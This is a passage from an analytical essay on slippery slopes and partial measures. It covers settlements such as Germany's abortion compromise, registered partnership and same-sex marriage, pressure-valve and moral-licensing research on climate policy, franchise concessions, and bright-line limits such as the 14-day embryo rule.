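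The deal has not satisfied demand for change. In 2022 the Bundestag repealed a neighbouring provision, paragraph 219a, under which a court had convicted a doctor for describing abortions on her website. The Humanist Association of Germany (2022) welcomed the repeal as "an important first step". In April 2024 an expert commission recommended decriminalizing early abortion (BMJ's *Abortion in Germany*, 2025), but the government that had appointed it collapsed that November. A cross-party bill would have legalized abortion on request up to 12 weeks and abolished the waiting period. The Berliner's *Why is abortion still a crime in Germany?* reports that campaigners handed lawmakers more than 300,000 signatures on 10 February 2025, and that CDU and FDP leaders ruled out a vote within hours.

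Pressure also comes from the other direction. Hausding (2026) reports in *Antrag zur Schwangerschaftskonfliktberatung* that the far-right AfD put a motion on the Bundestag's agenda for 9 July 2026 to bar the organization Pro Familia from abortion counselling.

It is uncertain how much of this stability comes from the deal. Wettig-Danielmeier told the chamber that parliamentary majorities had twice tested the limits of the constitution and lost both times. Eichhorn said that her party wanted to copy the court's 1993 order on counselling word for word. If the negotiators had failed in 1995, the court would still have been an obstacle to full legalization, and the rules might have looked much the same. The deal more clearly stopped the parties from taking each new law back to the court.

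### Civil unions and same-sex marriage

Many governments offered same-sex couples a civil union or registered partnership with many of the rights of marriage. By Volokh's test, this was closer to a step in one direction than to a compromise, because gay couples gained rights and their opponents kept little except the word "marriage". Supporters could still present it as a compromise.

In *Small Change*, the Dutch legal scholar Kees Waaldijk explains why governments so often chose this middle position. His "law of small change" holds that a legislature will advance the acceptance of homosexuality only if the change looks small or comes with a minor provision that reinforces the old condemnation. When Britain and Romania legalized sex between men, for example, they kept or introduced special offences for homosexual acts in public.

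The Netherlands introduced registered partnership in January 1998, and it differed from marriage in three main ways. If a woman gave birth, her registered partner did not become the child's second parent. Foreigners without a right of residence could not register. Pension funds could pay a surviving partner less than a widow or widower. Waaldijk found that the pressure for marriage then increased, because the new law had made the remaining differences conspicuous and removed most of the legal reasons for denying marriage to same-sex couples. In a survey for the Ministry of Justice, 80% of same-sex registered partners said they would have married if they could.

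Waaldijk was not a neutral observer, since he sat on the government commission whose majority recommended same-sex marriage in 1997. The parliamentary votes he reports also complicate his account. The lower house called for same-sex marriage by 81 votes to 60 in April 1996, nearly two years before anyone could register a partnership, and again by 81 to 56 in April 1998. Partnership had not satisfied the members who wanted marriage, but in its first months it hadn't visibly increased their number either.

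It did give the government a reason to refuse same-sex marriage in February 1998, when the cabinet argued that partnership and the new parenting laws already offered virtually equal rights. That refusal lasted only until August, when the governing parties renewed their coalition after an election and promised a marriage bill. The promise was much easier to make because the Christian Democrats had been out of government since 1994, for the first time in about eighty years. Same-sex marriage began on 1 April 2001.

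Other countries usually took longer. By the end of 2016, 23 European countries, not counting Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino, had introduced a national partnership scheme open to same-sex couples. Eighteen of the 23 had same-sex marriage by January 2025.

| Gap between partnership and marriage | Countries, with the year each scheme took effect |
|---|---|
| 3–4 years | Belgium (2000, 2003), Ireland (2011, 2015), Malta (2014, 2017), Netherlands (1998, 2001) |
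| 8–11 years | Austria (2010, 2019), Estonia (2016, 2024), Greece (2015, 2024), Luxembourg (2004, 2015), United Kingdom (2005, 2014; Northern Ireland 2020) |
| 14–16 years | Finland (2002, 2017), France (1999, 2013), Germany (2001, 2017), Iceland (1996, 2010), Norway (1993, 2009), Slovenia (2006, 2022), Sweden (1995, 2009), Switzerland (2007, 2022) |
| 23 years | Denmark (1989, 2012) |
| No same-sex marriage by January 2025 | Croatia (2014), Cyprus (2015), Czech Republic (2006), Hungary (2009), Italy (2016) |

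Partnership did not end the argument in most of these countries. Osterbur (2014) infers from this that campaigners wanted more than legal rights, since otherwise the debate would have stopped in many places once partnership provided those rights.

Of the 27 current members of the European Union, 19 had a partnership scheme by the end of 2016, and 14 of those had same-sex marriage by January 2025. Of the other eight, only Spain and Portugal did. These figures can't show whether partnership made marriage more likely, because countries where many people accepted gay couples were more likely to pass both laws. Volokh (2005) raises the same possibility about American gay-rights laws in *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*.

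We also can't tell from the count whether registered partnership delayed same-sex marriage. Denmark introduced the first partnership law in 1989 and allowed marriage 23 years later, while Spain went straight to marriage in 2005 without a national partnership scheme. Danish couples might have won marriage sooner if parliament had refused to pass partnership, or perhaps no Danish parliament of the 1990s would have passed a marriage law and partnership delayed nothing. No country much like Denmark rejected partnership in 1989, so there is no close comparison.

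### When settlements last

Three well-known histories suggest, but can't prove, what helps a settlement last. One condition is that both sides still have something to lose by reopening it. The Missouri Compromise didn't meet this condition, because Southern legislators could repeal its line limiting slavery without losing Missouri as a slave state. In Germany, both sides' gains depend on the same few provisions of the abortion law, so abortion-rights supporters who reopen it risk a stricter law, and opponents risk losing compulsory counselling.

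A compromise is also more likely to last if someone other than the parties can block the alternatives. The German court had done this before the deal was made, so it is hard to measure the parties' own commitment. No outside body protected the Missouri line in this way. When the Supreme Court ruled on it in the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, it held that Congress had never had the power to ban slavery north of the line.

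A deal can also fail because the dispute moves to something it does not cover. The Missouri negotiators drew a line through the Louisiana Purchase, and the quarrel resumed over land taken from Mexico. The repeal of paragraph 219a was a smaller change of this kind. It affected a peripheral part of the German settlement, and the main terms have so far survived.

Partnership schemes gave same-sex couples most of what marriage offered. This left opponents of same-sex marriage with few practical objections, while the couples still had an obvious grievance. A compromise like that is hard to defend unless something else protects it. In Hungary and Croatia, two of the five countries where partnership has not led to marriage, the constitution defines marriage as the union of a man and a woman.

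## Partial measures that weaken support for larger ones

People sometimes stop asking for a larger change (B) because a smaller one (A), called a pressure valve, has convinced them that someone is dealing with the problem. Suppose a town's water pipes contain lead, and parents are campaigning for the council to replace them (B). The council instead hands out free tap filters (A), which remove only a tenth of the lead. Residents conclude that the council is dealing with the problem. The local paper moves on to other stories, and people who felt guilty about missing the campaign's meetings stop feeling guilty. When the campaigners next ask for new pipes, they have lost half their supporters.

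This differs from satisfied demand, although in both cases fewer people ask for B. The moderates in Volokh's camera example got the limited cameras they wanted, and they would reject full surveillance however much they knew about either system. The residents still don't have the lead-free water they wanted, and they may return to the campaign if they learn how little the filters do.

### When political will runs out

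Schraub describes a similar loss of interest among legislators and judges, which he calls an exhaustion sticky slope. Once legislators have passed A for some group, they may feel that they have given that group enough attention and turn to other matters. The danger is greatest for minorities, who can't pass laws with their own votes and depend on rousing the majority. Judges who were sympathetic at first may also grow sceptical as years pass and nothing seems to change. The early cases often had extreme facts, so judges can say that later, less clear cases are different.

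In the aversive version, having supported A makes people feel less guilty about refusing B. Schraub draws on psychological research about people who are prejudiced but think prejudice is wrong, so they look for neutral reasons to act on it. In a 1981 experiment he cites, white participants were considerably less likely to help a Black person than a white one if they had a non-racial excuse for not helping. Someone who voted for last year's antidiscrimination law can use that vote as a similar excuse.

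Exhaustion and the pressure valve can depend on opposite beliefs. The residents with the filters think the problem is nearly solved, whereas Schraub's weary judges have begun to think that nothing will solve it. Evidence that A achieved little could therefore revive a campaign in the first town but end one that depends on those judges.

Schraub takes the idea of exhaustion partly from the law professor Darren Hutchinson. Hutchinson's *Racial Exhaustion* describes the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination in places such as inns and theatres. Less than two decades after the abolition of slavery, the Court wrote that it was time for Black Americans to stop being a "special favorite" of the law. Hutchinson finds the same kind of argument even earlier, in the debates over the Freedmen's Bureau, which Congress set up in 1865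 to help newly freed people. Opponents called such help redundant and burdensome when it had hardly begun. They can't have been worn out by reforms they had never supported, so at least some talk of exhaustion is what Schraub would call a pretext.

### The climate bill of 2009

The Waxman–Markey bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House of Representatives on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, according to Jones Day's *House Passes Waxman-Markey Climate Change Bill* (2009). Environmental groups had split over it. Ward's *Nine damned good reasons to heartily oppose the carbon trading bill* lists the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund among its supporters, and Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Public Citizen as opponents.

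TheClean.org, the coalition that Schraub quotes, feared that the bill would act as a pressure valve, but other opponents had different reasons. Inside Climate News' *Greenpeace* (2009) reported that Greenpeace withdrew its support because two weeks of bargaining with coal-state and industrial-state Democrats had weakened the bill. The Carbon Tax Center's *Action Alert Overhaul or Scrap ACESA* (2009) warned that emissions trading would create vested interests that would block later reforms. These interests would be an obstacle even if the public still wanted a carbon tax, because companies holding valuable permits would resist one.

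The bill died in the Senate, so nobody learned whether it would have reduced public pressure for a stronger law. Rejecting it did not bring a stronger law any sooner. Congress passed no major climate law until 2022, and that one relied on subsidies and did not cap emissions. The groups that opposed the bill may have been right that it would act as a pressure valve, but opposing it may still have left them worse off if public pressure was never going to be enough to pass the law they wanted.

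### Offering a nudge alongside a carbon tax

In an experiment, researchers can offer the first policy step to some people and not to others, which they can't do when studying the history of one bill. In 2019 the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether a mild energy policy reduces support for a carbon tax. The mild policy was a nudge, a measure that steers people's choices without forbidding anything. It would require electricity companies to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out. The tax was $40 per ton of carbon.

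Participants imagined that they were policymakers. In the first experiment, half of them could choose only between the tax and no policy. The other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so they had no practical reason to drop the tax in favor of the nudge. But support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second.

Later experiments emphasized the costs of the tax, changed the order of the questions about the two policies, or replaced the green nudge with a pension nudge, which enrolled workers in a savings plan by default. One experiment paired the pension nudge with the carbon tax, and two paired it with an expansion of Social Security, the American state pension.

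| Participants | Costly policy | Nudge | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | Carbon tax | Green energy | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people online | Carbon tax | Green energy | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people online | Carbon tax, costs emphasized | Green energy | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people online | Carbon tax, costs emphasized | Green energy | 45% | 26% |
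| 400 people online | Carbon tax, costs emphasized | Pension saving | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people online | Carbon tax | Green energy | 61% | 43% |
| 401 people online | Larger Social Security | Pension saving | 59% | 41% |
| 321 public policy graduates | Carbon tax | Green energy | 76% | 59% |
| 320 public policy graduates | Larger Social Security | Pension saving | 64% | 54% |

Three of the falls (72% to 63%, 46% to 38% and 64% to 54%) were small enough that chance could plausibly explain them. The rest were large, and in two of them a majority for the costly policy became a minority. A pension nudge did not affect support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the green nudge, which stayed around 86% in either order.

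The final experiment comes closest to distinguishing a pressure valve from satisfied demand. Among people who considered the tax first, 70% supported it, compared with 60% of those who considered the nudge first. Support for the tax was 72% in a third group, who also considered the nudge first but learned that it would have only a small effect and that most carbon emissions come from other sources. About 80% supported the nudge with or without this information. If the nudge had given people as much climate policy as they wanted, learning that it was weak should have made them want a stronger nudge or nothing, but they supported the tax about as much as people who had considered it first.

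Overestimating the nudge explains only part of the drop in support for the tax. Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, but even those who knew that the tax would do more became less willing to adopt it once the nudge was available. Telling people that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes also restored support, to 73%. Hagmann and his colleagues think that people who dislike paying for a solution are tempted to exaggerate what a cheap one can do. If so, A works best as a pressure valve when B is expensive and A lets people avoid the expense without feeling guilty.

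All these choices were hypothetical, and people made them within minutes of first reading about the policies, before they had lived with the nudge or seen whether emissions fell. The experiments therefore show that a mild policy can reduce support for a costly one when people consider them together, but not how long that loss would last after a government adopted the mild one.

### Saving energy at home

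After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down most of its reactors, and a campaign called *setsuden* ("power saving") asked households to use less electricity. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people in Japan and published the results in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). Half of the respondents used a checklist to mark the energy-saving actions they had taken, and the rest got no checklist. Those who completed the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the drop appeared across the political spectrum (Kubota 2017, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*).

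The checklist group also put more weight on individual action than on government action, and ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities. Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had first answered without it. Support for government action fell most among those who ticked the most boxes. Ticking a single easy action had no reliable effect. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* quotes the psychologist Susan Clayton, who compares the reasoning to going for a jog and then deciding there is no need to skip dessert.

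Both groups had lived through the same energy-saving campaign, and Werfel randomly assigned one to think about it before answering. The 13% therefore measures the effect of a reminder, not the effect of saving energy. Saving energy might itself have made people more favourable to a carbon tax, and the survey would not have detected that.

Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2021), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, ran a similar study in New Zealand with 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks, which are small rural properties. They gave some of the owners a message about the importance of individuals saving energy and reducing waste. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, the message lowered support for national climate policy more than it lowered support for biodiversity policy. As with the pension nudge, the first step most reduced support for a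 further step that addressed the same problem.

Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) found no such effect in two experiments, reported in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*. In the first, 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia each rated ten climate measures. Some rated eight changes in personal behaviour and two government policies, while others rated the reverse or an even mix. In the second, about 625 Australians were shown only personal measures, only government ones, or a science quiz with no climate measures. Support for government policy was about the same whatever people had been shown.

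This result can be reconciled with the carbon tax experiments because Ghasemi and colleagues showed people personal actions without offering them as an alternative to a tax. In one of the 2019 experiments, people who read about the green nudge but could not choose it supported the tax about as often as people who had read about pensions (45% and 44%). Support fell only when people could choose the nudge. The Australian and Iranian results do conflict with five experiments that Hagmann and other colleagues published in 2023, in which merely reading about individual measures led people to hold individuals more responsible and to rate government policies as less effective.

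Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires and how to fix it* (2025) describes a study in which messages about personal behaviour alone made Americans less willing to vote or demonstrate over the climate. This reduces political pressure even if people's opinions stay the same.

Opponents of B can take advantage of this by offering A. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, Nick Chater and Loewenstein argue that companies hostile to regulation have long encouraged the public to see social problems as matters of individual behaviour. The two count themselves among the researchers who helped, by promoting small behavioural fixes that turned out to have modest results. An opponent who uses A this way needs it to look substantial enough that B's supporters relax, but to achieve little.

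### Moral licensing

Werfel's respondents may have felt that their efforts had earned them the right to refuse a tax. Psychologists call this moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people feel freer to behave less well afterward. In the best-known early demonstration, which Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001, participants who first had a chance to show that they were not prejudiced were later more willing to say that a job would better suit a white person or a man. Werfel tested whether making people feel morally good lowered their support for government action, but the result was inconclusive.

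In 2015 Irene Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing, with 7,397 participants, and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. Published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had been rejecting studies that found no effect. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the evidence in 2019 to correct for this bias. One method of correction reduced the effect to 0.18 standard deviations, and another left no effect.

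Some direct attempts to repeat the experiments have also failed. An influential 2010 study found that students who bought green products in a laboratory shop were more likely to cheat and steal afterwards. Jan Urban and his colleagues tried three times to reproduce this result and failed each time. Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay preregistered a test in 2020, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They asked people to recall something good they had done and then gave them the chance to donate money. They found no licensing either.

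Rotella and others then examined when licensing does occur, in a 2025 meta-analysis of 111 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average effect was 0.61 standard deviations when someone else could observe the good act, but only 0.14 when nobody could. They concluded that licensing is mostly about reputation, because people who have shown others that they are decent risk less by doing something that looks less decent.

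If that is right, licensing should matter more for politicians than for voters. Few people, if any, see a citizen recycle or answer a survey, but a legislator's vote for A is on the public record, and the legislator can point to it when refusing B, as Schraub describes. This is an inference, since nearly all the experiments used students or people recruited online, and none followed legislators from one vote to the next.

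### Why a small request can lead to a larger one

A long line of research has found the opposite of licensing. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could come and spend two hours listing everything in the cupboards. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received no earlier call. In a second experiment, 17% of residents agreed to have a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving.

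Salespeople call this getting a foot in the door. The usual explanation is that people infer what they are like from what they do. Someone who has put up a small sign starts to see themselves as a person who cares about road safety, and refusing the large sign would not fit that view. The average effect is much weaker than in the famous examples. In a 1983 review, Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect.

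Doing something small for a cause can make a person more or less likely to do more for it. Truelove, Carrico and colleagues (2014) call any effect of a measure on behaviour it did not target "spillover", which can be positive or negative. The direction seems to depend on how people interpret their first act. Those who see it as progress towards a goal may relax, while those who see it as a sign of what they value have a reason to continue.

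Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, tested this by changing two features of Werfel's design. Their first study had 3,182 American participants after exclusions. Some ticked off which of 13 energy-saving actions they took, some also wrote a sentence or two on how those actions related to their values, and some did neither. Everyone then considered a state carbon tax of $50 per ton. One description said it would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, while the other emphasized that industries such as cement would have to pay.

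Across their two studies, reflecting on past actions reduced support for the tax only if the cost fell on individuals and people had not connected those actions to their values. Such people might feel that they had already done plenty and were now being made to pay as well. When people did connect the actions to their values, support rose. Werfel's study had the two features that make a fall most likely, since its checklist listed concrete acts and ordinary people could expect to pay the tax. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, therefore advises campaigners to present household actions as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change.

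Most government measures require even less effort from people than a checklist does. A household that the law enrols in a green energy plan has made no effort and learned nothing about its own values, so there is little reason to expect a foot-in-the-door effect. The plan can still reassure the household that somebody is tackling the problem. A policy that citizens have to take part in, such as a recycling scheme or a vote, is more likely to make them want to do more. The experiments support this only indirectly, because few compare a policy that people took part in with one that applied to them automatically.

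### Concessions that head off a revolt

Rulers have also used partial measures against people angry enough to overthrow them. In 2000 the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson published a model of why European elites gave poorer men the vote. In the model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in certain years, such as during a slump or after a lost war. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but once the danger has passed it has no reason to keep the promise. Extending the franchise (A) prevents revolution (B) because it lets the poor vote for redistribution every year, even when they can't threaten a revolution.

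A simplified version with invented figures shows how this works. Redistribution is worth 10 a year to the poor, and each year counts for 90% as much as the one before. A successful revolution would be worth 60 to them. With the vote, the poor get 10 every year, worth 100 in total, so they have no reason to revolt. Without it, they get 10 now and then 10 only in years when they can threaten the elite again. If the chance of such a year is *q*, the elite's promise of redistribution is worth 10 + 90*q*. When *q* is 80%, the promise is worth 82, which is enough to prevent a revolution. When *q* is 20%, it is worth only 28, and the elite has to extend the vote to the poor or face a revolution.

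The model predicts that elites permanently concede the vote when unrest is rare, because a population that can threaten them constantly can enforce their promises without it. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this helps explain why a strong socialist movement in imperial Germany won welfare programmes but little democracy.

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 appears to have been a concession designed to prevent the next step. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that nobody was more decidedly against universal suffrage than he was, and that his aim was "to put an end to such hopes and projects". Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that constituencies near the rural "Swing" riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect reformers. This is good evidence that the threat of disorder produces concessions, but weaker evidence about whether the concessions then remove the threat.

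### When a concession disappoints

Tsar Alexander II of Russia had the same aim as Grey. In 1856 he told the nobles of Moscow that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. His reform of February 1861 freed more than 20 million serfs from their landlords' personal control. But it left most of their obligations in place for two years, and peasants then had to pay for their land in instalments that could run for 49 years. Many received less land than they had farmed as serfs. Local landlords drew up the charters that fixed how much land each village would get and what it would owe.

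In 2015, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen used records of peasant disturbances from 1851 to 1871 to test whether the 1861 reform had calmed the countryside. Because districts with many serfs may always have differed from districts with few, they compared the change in unrest among former serfs with the change among other peasants, whom the reform did not cover. Disturbances among the former serfs rose sharply. In the researchers' view, this was because the reform gave peasants less than they had hoped for and left the nobility in charge of carrying it out.

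Suppose a serf owes a landlord 30 roubles' worth of labour a year. The tsar announces freedom, and the serf now expects to owe nothing. If the new charter sets the payment at 25 roubles, he is 5 roubles better off than before but 25 worse off than he expected. In the thermostat model, the announcement has raised what people want by far more than the reform has supplied. In April 1861, a peasant named Anton Petrov read the statute aloud in the village of Bezdna and announced that it gave the peasants full freedom and the land. Thousands gathered to protect him, and soldiers fired into the crowd, killing dozens.

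In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, poor citizens never make this kind of mistake because everyone knows what a concession is worth and receives it in full. In practice, people can misjudge a concession or receive less than they were promised. The announcement comes first and usually sounds more generous than what follows, and the people who carry out the concession may stand to lose by it. The tap filters in the opening example calmed the town because residents couldn't easily see how poorly the filters worked, whereas the serfs learned that their concession fell short as soon as the landlord's charter reached the village.

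Britain's Reform Act of 1832 disappointed people too. Working men had marched for it, but it gave the vote to only about one in five adult men in England and Wales, most of them with property. From 1838 the Chartist movement demanded votes for all men. Parliament rejected its petitions in 1839 and 1842, the second of which had more than three million signatures, and ignored its last in 1848. By then the middle-class reformers of 1832 had the vote, and many of them joined the tens of thousands of volunteers who enrolled as special constables to police the Chartists' final mass meeting in London. The Act had separated the people who still wanted universal suffrage from the allies who had made them dangerous. Most working men in the towns had to wait until 1867 for the vote, many in the countryside until 1884, and the rest of Britain's adult men until 1918.

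## Bright lines and entrenched limits

In 1837 Lord John Russell told the House of Commons that Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which he had steered through the House, was a final settlement. This earned him the nickname "Finality Jack". Nothing bound later Parliaments to agree, and in 1852 Russell himself proposed extending the vote. People who want a first step but fear the next usually look for something firmer than a politician's assurance, such as a limit so clear that nobody can cross it unnoticed, or one that an ordinary majority can't change.

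### Rights that make a first step safer

A measure, A, can fail even when most voters like it, because some of them fear it might lead to a further measure, B. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* gives one possible remedy, a constitutional right that rules out B but still allows A.

Suppose 35% of voters want gun registration whatever follows, 40% oppose it, and 25% like it but fear confiscation. This last group would gain 5 units of value from registration and lose 100 from confiscation. If they think registration raises the chance of confiscation by 10 percentage points, their expected loss is 10 units, twice their gain, so they vote no and registration fails with 35%. Now suppose the constitution protects gun ownership but allows some regulation, and they think registration would raise the chance of confiscation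 by only 2 percentage points. Their expected loss falls to 2 units, less than their gain of 5, so they vote yes and registration passes with 60%.

The right makes confiscation less likely whether or not registration passes, so both *p* and *q* fall. The gap between them also narrows, which is what reassures the wary voters.

This works only if people trust the courts to enforce the right, and it also depends heavily on how broad the right is. Volokh also warns that the right may expand. Judges and voters may come to value gun ownership more because the constitution protects it. They might then strike down registration itself, which would move the law back towards 0.

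Five years after Volokh's article, the US Supreme Court recognized such a right in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008). It struck down a ban on keeping handguns at home but said that many other gun laws remained valid. If the ruling had reassured wary gun owners, moderate controls should have become easier to pass. In 2013 the Senate considered a bill that would have extended background checks and also outlawed a national gun register, giving gun owners a second protection against confiscation. Opponents still warned that the bill would lead to a register, and it failed with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

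Volokh's caution has held up better. In 2022 the Court extended the right to carrying guns in public and struck down a New York licensing law that was more than a century old. But three of the six justices in the majority had joined the Court since 2017, so the change in membership explains the growth of the right at least as well as any change in attitudes that *Heller* produced.

### What makes a line hold

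In *Which slopes are slippery?*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1995) separated the complaint that something horrible lies at the bottom of a slippery slope from the complaint that any stopping place on the way down would be arbitrary. He also distinguished a reasonable line, which has a decent argument behind it, from an effective one, which people will respect in practice. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is effective although nobody can say why 30 is better than 31. A rule to drive at whatever speed is safe has a better argument behind it, but each driver will draw the line in a different place.

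Pointing to a reasonable line therefore answers only part of a slippery slope argument. LaFollette similarly argues in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that, on causal slopes, psychological, social or political pressures may still carry people across a line even if philosophers can show where to draw it.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that some lines are effective because they are obvious to both sides. If two people have to meet in New York but can't agree on a place beforehand, each will look for the place the other is most likely to pick, such as Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point and argued that limits in war work similarly. Two enemies can both understand "no poison gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Once one side has crossed the obvious line, neither knows where the other will stop.

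Focal points also help people who want to resist B act together. Suppose a town deletes its street-camera recordings after seven days, and ten groups dislike the idea of keeping them longer. If each group has its own threshold, the first protests at eight days, the second at nine, and so on. Only one group protests the first extension, and by the time the council proposes twelve days, the earlier extensions seem normal. If all ten groups treat seven days as the limit, they all protest the proposal for eight. Seven days works as a limit because each group expects the others to defend it, even though the number has no special merit.

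The people who draw a line may not be the ones who later apply it. Schauer (1985), a legal scholar whose work on slippery slopes Volokh draws on, noted that even the same person may later be unable or unwilling to apply a distinction they now understand and favour. He compared this to a smoker trying to quit who keeps no cigarettes in the house. Future judges are harder to rely on, because they may never have understood the distinction or may not want to preserve it.

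Judges have a reason to abandon a line that looks arbitrary. In an extract on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh considers what would have happened if the Supreme Court had allowed governments to punish flag-burning, profanity and grotesque sexual parodies but had protected all other offensive speech. He suspects that later justices would have found this list unappealing and turned to a broader principle about offensive speech. Judges may also give up a line because it is hard to apply. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, the Court came within one vote of abandoning the rule that obscene material has no constitutional protection, partly because the test for obscenity was so troublesome.

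Vague words can also let a legal rule expand case by case. A court may refuse to enforce a contract signed at gunpoint because the signer acted under duress. The next case might involve a threat to kill a beloved pet, and the one after that a threat to reveal an embarrassing secret. Because each case looks much like the last, judges who follow precedent may end up cancelling contracts they should have upheld. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, suggest that a sharp rule can stop this, for example by counting only physical threats as duress.

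They add that the slope may then reappear when someone challenges the rule itself. Their example is a rule that allows murderers to be executed only if their IQ is above 70. Judges who apply it never have to compare one defendant with another. But someone can still ask why a murderer who scores 71 can be executed when one who scores 70 cannot, and there is no good answer.

Florida had almost exactly this rule and faced a very similar objection. Freddie Lee Hall, a prisoner on death row, had scored 71 on an IQ test, one point above the state's strict cut-off of 70. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Florida could not use the cut-off, because it ignored the test's margin of error. The line was clear, but Florida had no power to keep it once the Supreme Court had rejected it.

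Rizzo and Whitman think allowing a few exceptions can sometimes protect a rule. In unusual circumstances, an American under 18 can ask a court to be treated as an adult, which makes the age limit seem less arbitrary to those with a strong case against it. But each exception may become a precedent for another with a slightly weaker justification.

### Clear limits and entrenched limits

Florida's rule shows that clarity and entrenchment are separate, and many limits have only one of these qualities.

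The American voting age is both a bright line and an entrenched limit. Rizzo and Whitman point out that 18 is arbitrary and might drift up or down if courts judged each voter's maturity. They say the constitution prevents this, but it only prevents the age from rising. The Twenty-Sixth Amendment bars governments from denying the vote to citizens aged 18 or over on account of age, but doesn't stop them from giving it to younger people. In 2013, Takoma Park, Maryland, lowered the voting age for city elections to 16.

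The constitution also forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", a limit as entrenched as the voting age but far less clear. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that these words did not prohibit executing people with an intellectual disability, and in 2002 it held that they did, although the wording had not changed. When the words are vague, whoever interprets them can move the limit without formally amending the text.

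A limit can also be clear without being entrenched. Britain limits embryo research to a number of days set in an ordinary Act of Parliament, which the next Parliament can change by a simple majority.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilization (IVF) was born in 1978. The British government then asked a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, whether to allow IVF and how to regulate it. In 1984 the committee recommended permitting research on human embryos (A), but only for 14 days after fertilization. Many people feared the next step (B), research on older embryos. A US government ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979, as *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* records.

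At about 14 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Background briefing 14 day rule Ethical considerations*, the committee considered this and when an embryo might begin to feel pain. The limit was a way to let some research go ahead while recognizing how strongly people disagreed about it. The committee did not believe that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14.

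In a 2017 article, Warnock conceded that the number might have been slightly different, but explained why the limit had to be a number. If the law had named a stage of development instead, a scientist accused of breaking it could have claimed that the embryo was growing unusually slowly, and experts would have had to investigate each case. But "everyone can count up to 14", and inspectors can check a laboratory's records. Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which made it a crime to keep an embryo for more than 14 days. The Act also requires research to stop when the primitive streak appears, if that happens sooner, but the outer limit doesn't depend on judging an embryo's development.

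Opponents predicted in 1990 that scientists would soon disregard the limit. Williams used much the same prediction, that longer and longer periods would end in experiments on developed embryos, as his example of a horrible result. Nothing of the kind happened for 26 years, but for most of that time nobody could grow an embryo long enough to break the law. Warnock recalled that laboratories usually kept embryos alive for three to five days, and that before 2016 nobody had managed more than nine. *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022), a discussion paper by the British regulator, HFEA, called the original limit "in one sense theoretical".

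In 2016 researchers kept a human embryo alive for 13 days and then destroyed it to comply with the 14-day limit. Proposals to extend the limit followed quickly. In 2018, *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* answered the objection that an embryo becomes an individual, with more potential to be a person, after day 14. The paper argued that a research embryo has no such potential because scientists have already decided to destroy it.

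The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped its own 14-day limit in May 2021. Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body* noted that the society did not replace it with another number. ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2021) calls for public discussion first. If the public broadly supports longer research and the law allows it, a specialist committee could then decide whether a particular project justifies going past 14 days. The same document states that nobody could yet grow an embryo that long, so the society dropped the limit before scientists were able to exceed it.

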